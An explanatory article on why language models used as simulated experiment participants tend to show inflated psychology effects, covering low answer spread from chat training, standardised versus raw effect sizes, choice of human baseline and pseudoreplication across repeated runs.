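# Why Classic Psychology Effects Come Out Exaggerated in Language Models

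## What counts as an exaggerated effect

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Since about 2022, researchers in psychology, economics and computer science have given these programs the written materials from experiments designed for people and recorded the output as if it came from a human subject. Some want a cheap trial run before they recruit anyone, while others want to study the models themselves. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a methodological guide, notes that companies already sell AI participants for market research.

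Many of these experiments find the textbook result, only larger. An effect here is a difference that the experimenter causes by treating two groups differently. It is exaggerated when it is larger in the model's answers than in people's. Checking this takes care, because researchers measure the size of an effect in more than one way and compare models with more than one set of people.

### The classic effects

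In anchoring, an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. They then asked the subjects to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw a 10 and 45 for those who saw a 65.

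A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by a change in wording alone. The disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes an outbreak that threatens 600 lives. One programme saves 200 people for certain; the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Of the students who read this version, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% of those who read the same option as "400 people will die".

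Conformity is the tendency to go along with a majority. In the best-known experiments on it, from the 1950s, Solomon Asch seated a subject among people who were secretly working for him and who all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines. Many subjects gave the same wrong answer at least some of the time.

Writing an essay against one's own opinion can shift that opinion towards the essay. Cognitive dissonance theory holds that people are uncomfortable when their actions and beliefs clash, and it predicts a larger shift in writers who felt free to refuse. A large replication later did not find that difference.

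Omission bias is the tendency to treat harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm done by not acting. For example, a parent shows this bias by refusing a vaccine that kills 5 children in 10,000 when the disease it prevents would kill 10.

### How a model becomes a participant

Each run of a model on an experiment's text counts as one simulated participant. The researcher writes a prompt that describes the situation and stops where a participant would answer, and the model continues the text. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) used an early version of this method in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. In one of their prompts, Ms. Olson has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the text stops just before her answer. Her name is a minimal persona, a description of the person the model should imitate. Aher and colleagues combined two titles with 500 surnames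 to create 1,000 such personas. Other researchers add age, income or party, and some leave the persona out. Each run starts with an empty context window (the text the model can draw on when it produces the next word), so nothing carries over from one participant to the next.

Differences between participants can also come from chance. A model computes a probability for every possible next word, and a random draw then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks a word other than the most likely one. If word i has the score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is proportional to e^(zᵢ/T). At T = 1, which Aher and colleagues used, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Near zero, the draw almost always picks the most likely word. When a question has only a few permitted answers, a researcher can read their probabilities directly instead of drawing, because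 they equal the share each answer would get over infinitely many runs.

All this assumes that repeated runs vary roughly as people do. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this assumption on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. They ran 100 combinations of a persona and an opinion question fifty times each at temperature 1. For 57 of the combinations, all fifty answers were the same. Raising the temperature does not help much. On some of their tasks, the top answer's score was 14 higher than the runner-up's, which makes it about a million times more likely. A 70–30 split between the two would require a temperature of 14/ln(7/3), or about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

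The same model did better when Jang and colleagues asked it to forecast, in a single run without personas, how the public's answers would divide. They measured the gap to real survey results by total variation distance, the share of answers one would have to change to make the two distributions match. It was 0.22 for the single forecast and 0.46 for the pooled personas. So the same model can give quite different results when it predicts an experiment's outcome and when it takes part in the experiment.

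Aher and colleagues ran four experiments on OpenAI's models of the time, and three gave broadly the same results as they do with people. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Their largest model nearly always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted a dollar or less, which is close to the human pattern, while the smallest models' answers didn't depend on the amount. The largest model's answers also varied with the players' names. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man 20% of the time. Human studies often report gender differences in this game, but not consistent ones. The largest model also reproduced people's trouble with "garden path" sentences, which are grammatical but mislead the reader halfway through.

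The third success was Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, in which an experimenter orders the subject to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. Of Milgram's 40 subjects, 26 (65%) continued to the end, compared with 75% of 100 simulated subjects. With only 40 people, the human figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, so the gap is not evidence of exaggeration.

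Because the models had almost certainly read about Milgram, Aher and colleagues wrote a new scenario, in which the subject keeps a drowsy driver awake by submerging him in water. Again, 75 of 100 carried on. This is weak evidence against the textbook explanation, the hypothesis that models reproduce an effect as books and articles describe it rather than as people show it. The evidence is weak because, as Aher and colleagues acknowledge, the new story has the same structure as the old one.

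### Base models and chat training

Developers build a model in two phases. The first produces a base model, which can only continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. The second phase, chat training, turns the base model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests with good replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and the model is then trained further to produce the kind they prefer. The models behind consumer products have all had chat training, and most experiments with simulated participants use these models.

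Aher and colleagues' fourth experiment gave an early sign that this second phase matters. It tested the wisdom of crowds, in which the median (middle value) of many people's guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses are, because individual errors cancel. The prompt told each simulated person not to look anything up and to guess if unsure. The table gives the median answer to four of the ten questions, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) in brackets. The human figures come from an earlier study with 52 subjects, and davinci is a base model.

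| Question | Correct | People | davinci | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Earth days in a Martian year | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (0) |

Aher and colleagues called this the "hyper-accuracy distortion". At least half of the simulated people in each GPT-4 crowd gave the same answer, and even the small error on the speed of sound was shared. Such a crowd has almost no individual errors to cancel out, so the wisdom-of-crowds effect disappears. The distortion grew as OpenAI's models received more chat training, so Aher and colleagues suspected that this training was the cause, but OpenAI had not published enough about the models for them to be sure.

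*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) may report a related effect. Groups of simulated people discussed a classic card puzzle and reached agreement more often than the human groups they imitated. When the experimenters changed the puzzle so that a memorised solution no longer fitted, the simulated groups still converged, but mostly on wrong answers. Their accuracy on the original puzzle may therefore have come from the model using its own knowledge of the solution while playing the simulated people.

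Newer comparisons of base and chat-trained models support the suspicion that chat training reduces spread, meaning how much answers differ from one run to the next. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 200 factual questions, asking each question ten times. The base version's ten answers fell into 9.26 distinct groups on average, and the chat-trained version's into 3.58. The groups were based on shared word pairs, so some of the base model's variety may be in phrasing. Jang and colleagues avoid that problem by using tasks with a fixed set of answers and a stated target, such as 70% A and 30% B. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released every training stage, the distance from the target rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after instruction tuning and 0.44 at the end of chat training. More training alone does not explain the rise,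 since a Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions of extra words, mostly computer code, got no worse.

The training stages do not have the same effects in every study. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which put questions from the World Values Survey to the Tulu models, instruction tuning removed about half of the spread in answers, and the next stage, preference training, restored a little. Base models are also not always better stand-ins for people. Jang and colleagues found that they too were unreliable at hitting a target. In *SimBench* (2025), base models matched human answers best on questions that divide people, while chat-trained models did best on questions where people agree.

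### Raw and standardised effects

The raw effect is the plain difference between two conditions, in the units of the answer scale:

raw effect = M₁ − M₂

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average answers in the two groups. For choices the raw effect is a difference in percentage points; in the disease problem it is 72 − 22 = 50. Raw effects are easy to read but hard to compare across studies that use different scales. Psychologists therefore often divide by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far individual answers lie from their group's average. The result is the standardised effect, or Cohen's d. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the version for two separate groups:

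d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √{ [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) }

The group sizes are n₁ and n₂, the standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, and s is the pooled standard deviation. Suppose two groups of 50 people rate a policy from 1 to 7. One group averages 4.8 and the other 4.2, and the standard deviation is 1.2 in both. The raw effect is 0.6 points, so d is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, or half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the first group outscores a random member of the second about 64% of the time.

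Textbooks often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens considers these labels arbitrary and prefers to compare an effect with others in the same literature. For comparisons with models, it matters more that d has no upper limit, unlike a raw effect (at most 6 points on this scale, or 100 percentage points for choices). A model whose answers barely vary can therefore reach a very large d from an ordinary raw difference. Standardised effects also depend on the study's design. Lakens shows that with the same two averages, 7.7 and 8.7, a related measure, the share of variance explained, is 0.26 if two separate groups gave the answers and 0.71 if the same people gave both.

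### Three yardsticks

The easiest human effect size to find is the one in the original article. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises work by Cui and colleagues that compared GPT-4 with published results from dozens of experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, often at a larger size than in people. But the original figures are unreliable, because journals prefer striking results, which pushes published effects up, and many of the samples were small.

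Large replications give more stable estimates of effect size. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) retested thirteen effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. The framing effect in the disease problem fell from a d of 1.13 in the original study to 0.60. Anchoring rose from 0.93 to between 1.17 and 2.42 depending on the question, although the 0.93 came from a different design and is only loosely comparable. In *Many Labs 2*, a 2018 successor, 15 of 28 findings replicated.

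The remaining baseline is a matched human sample, people who get the same materials as the model in the same study. To see how much the choice of baseline can matter, suppose a model shows a framing effect of d = 0.90 on the disease problem, and 200 people recruited for the same study show an effect of d = 0.85.

| Human yardstick | Human d | Model's d ÷ human d |
|---|---|---|
| Original study (1981) | 1.13 | 0.80 |
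| Large replication (2014) | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Matched sample (invented) | 0.85 | 1.06 |

The same model's answers show an effect that is smaller than the original study's, 50% larger than the replication's and about equal to the matched sample's. For anchoring, the comparison can reverse because the replication effect is sometimes larger than the original. A model with a d of 1.5 on the population of Chicago would look exaggerated beside the original 0.93 but weak beside the 1.79 that Klein and colleagues found.

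A matched sample is usually the best of the three because wording, answer scale and year are the same for both sides. A difference in wording alone can distort a comparison. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that when slight changes to test items greatly altered their meaning, the models' answers diverged from people's. This happened even with CENTAUR, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. They recommend checking models against human responses in every new application. The drawback of a matched sample is that it may be too small to give a precise estimate. With 100 people per wording, the 95% margin around the invented 0.85 would run from roughly 0.5 to 1.2, which includes both the 1981 result and the replication.

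## Predicted results for 70 survey experiments

A handful of famous effects cannot show whether models exaggerate in general. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, compared GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, with people on hundreds of effects. The paper came out as a preprint in 2024, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

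Their archive holds 70 survey experiments, in which people read one of several texts and then answer the same questions. For all 70, the original researchers used nationally representative samples of Americans and preregistered their plans, filing them before collecting data. Preregistration makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result, so these human effects are a better benchmark than those in older journal articles. The preprint covers 476 effects and 105,165 participants, and the *Nature* version covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

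For each experiment, Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the text from one condition and the survey question, and asked it to estimate how that person would respond. Together, the descriptions formed a representative sample. The researchers then calculated the predicted effect by comparing the simulated answers across conditions, as one would with human answers.

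In the preprint, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, and the model's predictions were at least as good as people's forecasts of the same results. For studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, the correlation was 0.90. The model cannot have recalled those results, which counts against the simplest form of the textbook explanation, though it may have read about similar experiments. Accuracy was lower in a second archive, made up of megastudies, which test many treatments within one large experiment. The *Nature* version includes 15 megastudies with 606 effects, and the model predicted these about as well as pooled expert forecasts did.

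### The size of the overestimate

Correlation does not depend on scale, so it would still have been 0.85 if GPT-4 had predicted every effect to be ten times as large. GPT-4's predictions were too large. The typical error was 10.9 percentage points, and it fell to 5.3 when Hewitt and colleagues multiplied every prediction by 0.56.

These are raw effects, calculated without the standard deviation of the answers, so small spread in the denominator of Cohen's d cannot be the cause. Small spread could still distort a raw effect in another way. Suppose a message raises people's support for a policy from 45% to 55%. A model that always gives the most likely answer would go from 0% to 100%. If the message raised support from 60% to 70% instead, the same model would stay at 100% and show no effect. Averaging over many different personas should reduce these jumps, but only if the personas' answers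 differ.

Taken at face value, the factor of 0.56 means that GPT-4 exaggerated by 1/0.56, or about 1.8 times. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, puts the predicted effects at around twice the size of the real ones. Part of this comes from imperfect prediction, however. The best straight-line correction for a set of forecasts has the slope

b = r × (s_real / s_predicted)

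where r is the correlation and the two s's are the standard deviations of the real and the predicted effects. Even with exactly the right spread, GPT-4's predictions would need a slope of 0.85, because some of the largest predictions are large by mistake. Rearranging the formula gives the ratio of the two spreads:

s_predicted / s_real = r / b = 0.85 / 0.56 ≈ 1.5

So the predictions were about 1.5 times as spread out as the real effects. The remaining factor, 1/0.85 or about 1.2, reflects imperfect prediction. Because of it, the size of the exaggeration depends on whether one starts from the prediction or from the real effect. When GPT-4 predicts 10 points, the best guess at the real effect is 5.6 points, but GPT-4's average prediction for a real effect of 10 points is about 13.

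The calculation is approximate because it treats 0.56 as an ordinary regression slope for the same effects that gave the correlation of 0.85, and it ignores any constant error in the predictions. Sampling error in the human results also makes the real effects look more spread out than they are, so the true ratio is probably a little above 1.5.

The human forecasters also overestimated effects, though less than GPT-4 did. Rescaling reduced their error from 8.4 to 6.0 points, or 0.71 of its original size, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4. Rescaling helps any imperfect forecast a little, but the human forecasters' improvement is too large to be explained that way. If forecasts have the right spread, the best rescaling multiplies the root-mean-square error by √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between forecasts and results. That factor is 0.96 for a correlation of 0.85 and 0.87 for a correlation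 of 0.5. Forecasts with the right spread could reach 0.71 only if they were almost uncorrelated with the results.

### Replication counts

Many broad comparisons would have missed this overestimate because they count how many published findings a model reproduces. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of such work, describes a study that tested 133 effects from 45 publications on media and communication, using more than 19,000 personas run on Anthropic's Claude 3.5. According to the review, the personas reproduced 76% of main effects and 68% of all effects. The study's own report, *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), found that the personas more often reproduced effects that were larger in the original publications.

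Interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, are harder for models to reproduce. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, GPT-4 reproduced 46% to 63% of them in the work by Cui and colleagues, a lower rate than for main effects. GPT-4 also produced significant results where the original studies had found none. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) gave nine laboratory experiments on business operations to 11 models. Newer and larger models reproduced more of the findings, but nearly all failed on at least one experiment, most often one about how waiting time affects purchases.

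Results are similar for field experiments, which observe people in their ordinary surroundings. *Simulating Public Opinion* summarises a project in which GPT-4 chose between possible outcomes for 319 published field experiments. GPT-4 was right about 78% of the time, but less often for studies on gender or studies conducted outside Western countries.

These counts mostly record whether an effect points the right way and is statistically significant. Significance depends heavily on the number of participants, and simulated participants cost very little. At the usual 5% level, d has to reach about 0.4 to be significant with 50 participants per group, but only 0.09 with 1,000. A model's result can count as a successful replication whether its effect is a quarter of the human effect or four times as large.

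### Participant or forecaster

GPT-4 and human forecasters both overestimated the effects, perhaps for the same reason. Each prompt in the 70-experiment study described an individual and asked the model to estimate that person's answer, so the model may have been forecasting other people's responses rather than answering as a participant. A forecaster sees the message next to the question it is meant to influence and can easily work out the purpose of the experiment. Real participants may skim the message, have heard the argument before or hold a settled opinion. A forecaster who makes too little allowance for this will predict too large an effect.

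GPT-4 can forecast results without playing a participant. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues asked it to predict the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception (*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, 2024). Its forecasts correlated 0.89 with the real effect sizes, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. These correlations don't show whether the forecasts were too large.

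The results of Jang and colleagues are also hard to explain under the forecaster reading. They found that single forecasts of public opinion were much more accurate than pooled personas from the same model. If playing a persona were only another way of forecasting, the two methods should have agreed more closely. However, their task was to predict how opinion was divided, not the effect of a treatment. A direct test would have one model forecast the results of a set of experiments and also respond to the same experiments as personas, then compare the effect sizes.

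### A headline test with the opposite result

In an analysis by the music-streaming company Spotify, a model asked outright for a forecast understated effects, which suggests that forecasting does not in itself lead to exaggeration. Companies like Spotify run A/B tests, which show two versions of something to random groups of users and compare what the users do. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* examines whether a model's predictions could replace those users.

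The data came from Upworthy, a website that ran more than 32,000 headline tests between 2013 and 2015. The paper behind Spotify's article, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), uses the 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, predicted the percentage of typical Facebook users who would click on each headline. The prompt contained no persona. The researchers averaged ten predictions per headline, generated at a temperature of 0.7.

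Among real readers, phrasing a headline as a question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The model predicted a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. The difference is larger than chance would easily produce, but the 39% is imprecise, since the standard errors of the two estimates imply a 95% range of roughly 13% to 65%. Spotify concludes that raw model predictions make treatments look less effective than they are, which is a broad claim to base on one feature of headlines.

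Memorization probably did not help or hurt the model much. When the researchers gave it the first four words of 300 headlines, its completions shared few words with the originals.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* attributes the shrinkage to noise in the model's answers. Suppose each answer is the model's average forecast, θ, plus a random error with variance σ². A regression that uses one such answer to predict human clicks will, on average, recover only part of the true effect. Leaving other variables aside, that part is

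R = Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + σ²)

Averaging ten answers divides σ² by ten and brings R closer to 1. This argument works for estimates that pass through a regression, including the paper's own corrected estimates. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of correction statistical calibration. The argument is less convincing for the raw 39%, which is a plain difference between two averages, because random errors with a mean of zero cancel out of such a difference. The more likely explanation is that the question form affected the model's forecasts less than it affected readers' clicks.

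So forecasts can be too small or too large. GPT-4 may still have been forecasting the results of the 70 experiments, but that alone cannot explain why the predicted effects were inflated.

### People and models under the same analysis

Some differences between studies come from the statistics, not the models. Several 2026 studies avoid this problem by analyzing human and simulated answers the same way.

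In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 244 saw each headline with a label, such as "Inaccurate" or "Accurate", that they knew came from an AI system. Three models then rated the same headlines, with a persona based on each participant. The table shows the share of variance in the ratings that the labels explain, after allowing for political affiliation. It also shows how much higher people rated headlines that leaned towards their own side than those that leaned towards the other.

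| | Variance explained by labels | Own side minus other side |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.18 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% | about 0 |

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, came close to the human figures. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, showed smaller effects than people on both measures. The responses of Llama, a very small model from Meta, varied far too much with the labels and not at all with political leaning. The labels explained 16.8% of the variance in Llama's responses, 56 times the human figure, but this ratio overstates the difference in effect size because the share of variance grows roughly with the square of an effect. Measured as d, the effect was roughly 0.9 for Llama and 0.1 for people. The models also ran at temperature zero, so low spread in the responses may explain some of Llama's larger effect.

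Across 63 combinations of headline, affiliation and label, the raw changes in GPT-5.2's ratings correlated 0.86 with those in people's ratings and were close to them in size. Gemma's correlation was nearly as high, at 0.85, but its changes were smaller than people's. A model can therefore rank effects well and still underestimate their size.

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used a much larger experiment on climate change, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. It tested 11 treatments, such as a message about scientific consensus and a letter to future generations. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies and an environmental task that could result in up to eight trees being planted. Three inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, answered as each participant,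 also at temperature zero.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average. Simple regressions, which had the advantage of learning from human answers, were off by 23 to 24. But the models' errors on treatment effects were about twice as large as the regressions' errors, at roughly 9 points compared with 4.

Making the answers more realistic did not fix this. When Li and Ji added real answers from similar respondents to the prompt, individual simulated answers became more accurate, but the errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For the tree-planting task, Claude's error rose from 8 to 44 points. A prompt that made the models reason through a person's values and beliefs before answering did better, with errors of 5 to 6 points overall, although its individual answers were not consistently more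 accurate.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also used the disease problem in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They gave GPT-4o three foreign-policy experiments that Kertzer and colleagues had run with people and published in 2022. In the first, the disease problem, participants chose between two responses to an epidemic. In the other two, they judged whether a military incident, with or without deaths, was deliberate, and rated a proposal that came from either their own side or an adversary. In the human experiments, 760 people decided alone, and others discussed the question in groups, either as equals or as advisers to a leader.

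For individuals, GPT-4o with personas matched the human pattern. The wording of the epidemic problem and the deaths in the incident each had a significant effect, while the source of the proposal had none. Without personas, the model reacted to the source of the proposal, which people did not. For groups, the simulation got the direction right in five of six comparisons, but one human effect became too weak to detect. Deaths made human groups of equals more likely to see hostile intent, whereas the simulated groups settled on caution. The transcripts suggest that the simulated groups put great weight on a phrase in the text about the lack of further information.

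Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the same personal traits made people and personas more responsive to a treatment, as they should if personas are good stand-ins for participants. Of 108 combinations of trait and treatment, six were significant in people and eleven in the model, with no overlap. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about five significant results out of 108, so there may have been very little real variation for the model to reproduce. The lack of overlap is therefore only weak evidence for the forecaster reading, in which the model predicts average reactions and not individual ones.

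### Why some effects grow and others shrink

The choice of model explains part of the difference. In the headline ratings, GPT-5.2, Gemma and Llama received the same prompts, but their label effects ranged from a third of the human share of variance to 56 times that share. Size alone does not explain this range, since Gemma and Llama are both small, but Gemma's effects were too weak and Llama's were too strong. GPT-5.2 is the newest of the three, but one good result from it does not show that newer models no longer produce exaggerated effects.

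The same model can also err in both directions. GPT-4o-mini underestimated the effect of question headlines in the Spotify analysis and overestimated the effect of several climate messages on attitudes in the study by Li and Ji, so the materials must matter too. A persuasive message contains the conclusion that readers are supposed to reach, and the survey questions are about that conclusion, but a headline phrased as a question contains no information about whether people will click on it. The results for Llama fit this contrast, because the credibility labels spelled out how accurate a headline was, while the model had to infer the headline's political leaning from the wording.

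In the climate experiment, people's belief in climate change correlated only weakly (0.11) with how much they did in the tree-planting task. In GPT-4o-mini's answers the correlation was 0.39, even though it answered the two parts separately. The model seems to have inferred behaviour partly from attitudes. Even so, it overestimated some effects on behaviour and underestimated others, such as the effect of an exercise about one's future self on the tree-planting task.

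Comparisons between studies cannot separate these influences because the studies differ in model, subject and outcome at once. Li and Ji provide better evidence because they edited the text of three treatments and left the personas unchanged. When they reversed the argument in the message about scientific consensus, GPT-4o-mini's overestimate fell by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 points for policy support. The estimates for the tree-planting task did not follow the direction of the edits. These results suggest that the model's predictions about attitudes depend on the argument in the text. However, milder edits, including a paraphrase, sometimes lowered the overestimate about as much.

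## Ratings of intuitive and deliberate thinkers

The overestimates for the 70 survey experiments were in raw effects. A model can also match people's average answers closely and still show a much larger standardised effect, because its answers vary less from run to run. This probably happened in a study of how people judge fast and slow thinkers.

In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) gave people short descriptions of strangers. Some strangers follow their intuition and spend little time or effort on a problem, while others reflect deeply and spend a lot of both. Each description either says the person's answers are very accurate, says they are very inaccurate, or doesn't mention accuracy. Every participant rated all six combinations from 0 to 10 on three questions, such as how smart the person is, and the researchers averaged the three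 ratings.

In Study 1, 239 people preferred the slow thinker at every level of accuracy, and most strongly when they knew nothing about accuracy. The standardised effects (d) ranged from 0.53 to 1.58. Six follow-up studies, including one in France and one in India, found the same preference. It also held when participants bet on who would solve a problem with money at stake, as 77% chose the accurate slow thinker and 22% the accurate fast one.

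De Neys and Raoelison also gave the descriptions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 240 times each at temperature 1. Like the human raters, both models rated the slow thinker higher. Their average ratings differed from the human ones by only 0.62 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.44 points for GPT-4. But the models' d ranged from 1.44 to 4.77, so even their smallest d was almost as large as the largest human d in Study 1. De Neys and Raoelison suggest that the models learned a belief common in written language. That would explain why the averages agree, but not why the models' largest d is three times the largest human d.

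### Dividing by a smaller spread

With Δ for the raw effect and s for the standard deviation, Cohen's d is Δ/s, and the ratio between the model's d and the human d is

d_model / d_human = (Δ_model / Δ_human) × (s_human / s_model)

A model's d can therefore exceed the human one because its raw effect is larger, because its answers vary less, or both. The formula holds for any version of d, as long as the researchers calculate it the same way for people and models. Here are three invented cases on a scale from 0 to 10:

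| | Raw effect | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Model with the same raw effect | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Model with half the raw effect | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

When raw effects are equal, a spread one quarter as large makes d four times as large. In the last row, the model's raw effect is half that of people, but its d is twice theirs. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to validity in psychological research on language models, describes a more extreme possible case, where a treatment shifts moral ratings significantly although all the answers lie within 0.3 points of each other on a 7-point scale. If the standard deviation in such a study were 0.05, a shift of 0.15 points would give a d of 3.

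The averages that De Neys and Raoelison report limit how much of the gap can come from raw effects. GPT-4's raw effect is the difference between two averages. If each average is off by 0.44 points, the raw effect is off by at most 0.88 points, and by nothing if both errors go in the same direction. For GPT-3.5, the limit is 1.24 points. These limits apply to the average over the three levels of accuracy, not to each level separately.

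In a later study in the same series, people rated the slow thinker 2.80 points higher than the fast one when accuracy was unknown. Adding 1.24 points would increase that preference by 44%, far less than tripling it. Where the human preference was weaker, an extra point could have doubled the raw effect. Low variation in the ratings is therefore probably the main reason for the largest d values, but larger raw effects may have contributed to the smaller ones.

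Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing both raw effects by the human standard deviation, which gives a measure called Glass's Δ. In the table, Glass's Δ is 1.0 for the model that reacts as people do and 0.5 for the model that reacts half as much.

### Why 240 runs are not 240 people

The p-values differ even more than the effect sizes. The smallest was about 10⁻⁵⁰ in Study 1 and about 10⁻¹³⁴ for the models. One reason is that the models' answers vary little, and the test statistic, like the effect size, has that variation in its denominator. The other reason is what the test counts as a participant.

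A p-value from human data is about the population the participants came from. People differ in experience and opinion, and the standard error allows for the chance that another 239 people from that population would have answered differently. The runs in this study differed only in the order of the descriptions and in the random draws that pick each word. Schröder and colleagues compare a language model to a die with billions of sides, labelled with possible next words, that is rolled again for every word. Rolling one die 240 times gives a good estimate of how that die falls, but no information about other dice.

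Pseudoreplication is the statistical error of treating repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many. The glossary of FORRT, a network for teaching open research methods, gives the example of taking several data points from one participant. According to *From Prompts to Constructs*, the same error occurs with language models when a researcher analyses 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

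Suppose that each run rates both thinkers, that the average difference is 2 points, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across 240 runs. The usual standard error is 0.5/√240, or 0.03, and the test statistic t is about 62. Now suppose that rewording the descriptions or changing the model would typically move the average difference by τ = 0.5 points. The standard error for a claim that goes beyond this one model and wording is

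SE = √(τ² + s²/n) = √(0.5² + 0.5²/240) ≈ 0.50

and t falls to 4. More runs shrink only s²/n. A million of them would leave the standard error at 0.50, and a study with a single wording and a single model cannot estimate τ at all.

For this reason, Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to decide in advance what counts as one unit. They can then average the runs within each unit, or use a statistical model that allows for the grouping, and repeat the test with other prompts and models. The tiny p-values still establish the narrower claim that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate slow thinkers higher when given these descriptions.

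### Choices between two options

When the answers are choices, small spread can distort the raw effect as well. In the extreme case, a model always gives the most likely answer, so the share choosing an option jumps from 0% to 100% when that answer changes. Milder distortion can be measured in log-odds. If a share p of participants chooses an option, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Suppose 45% of people choose an option in one condition and 55% in the other. The log-odds are −0.20 and +0.20. Multiplying them by five gives −1.00 and +1.00, or about 27% and 73%, which increases the effect from 10 percentage points to 46.

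A temperature of 0.2 does exactly this to a question with two one-word answers, because it divides the model's scores by 0.2. Anything else that makes a model favour its likeliest answer more strongly has a similar effect. What happens to the raw effect depends on where the human answers start:

| People | Effect | Log-odds multiplied by five | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 10 points | 27% and 73% | 46 points |
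| 60% and 70% | 10 points | 88% and 99% | 10 points |
| 80% and 90% | 10 points | 99.90% and 99.998% | 0.1 points |

With a factor of five, small effects grow if the human share is between about 35% and 65% and shrink outside that range. Small spread could explain some overestimated raw effects, but it would also produce underestimates where most people already agree. The calculation also assumes that the model favors the same option as people do, only more strongly, which is often not the case.

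### The "correct answer" effect

In an early replication project, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave 14 studies from the *Many Labs 2* project to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. They ran each study about 1,000 times at temperature 1. In six of the 14, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, leaving too little variation to analyse the results. The researchers called this the "correct answer" effect because the model answered questions of taste, politics and morality as if they had one right answer.

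One question offered a choice between a kiss from a favourite movie star and $50. People split 51% to 49%, while the model chose the kiss in all 520 runs. In another study, 49% of people would travel to a distant shop for a discount on a cheap item, but only 32% would travel for the same saving on an expensive one. The model always chose to travel, so the 17-point effect disappeared. Sharpening alone cannot explain this, because multiplying the human log-odds by five would give 45% and 2%. The model's typical answer must also have differed from people's.

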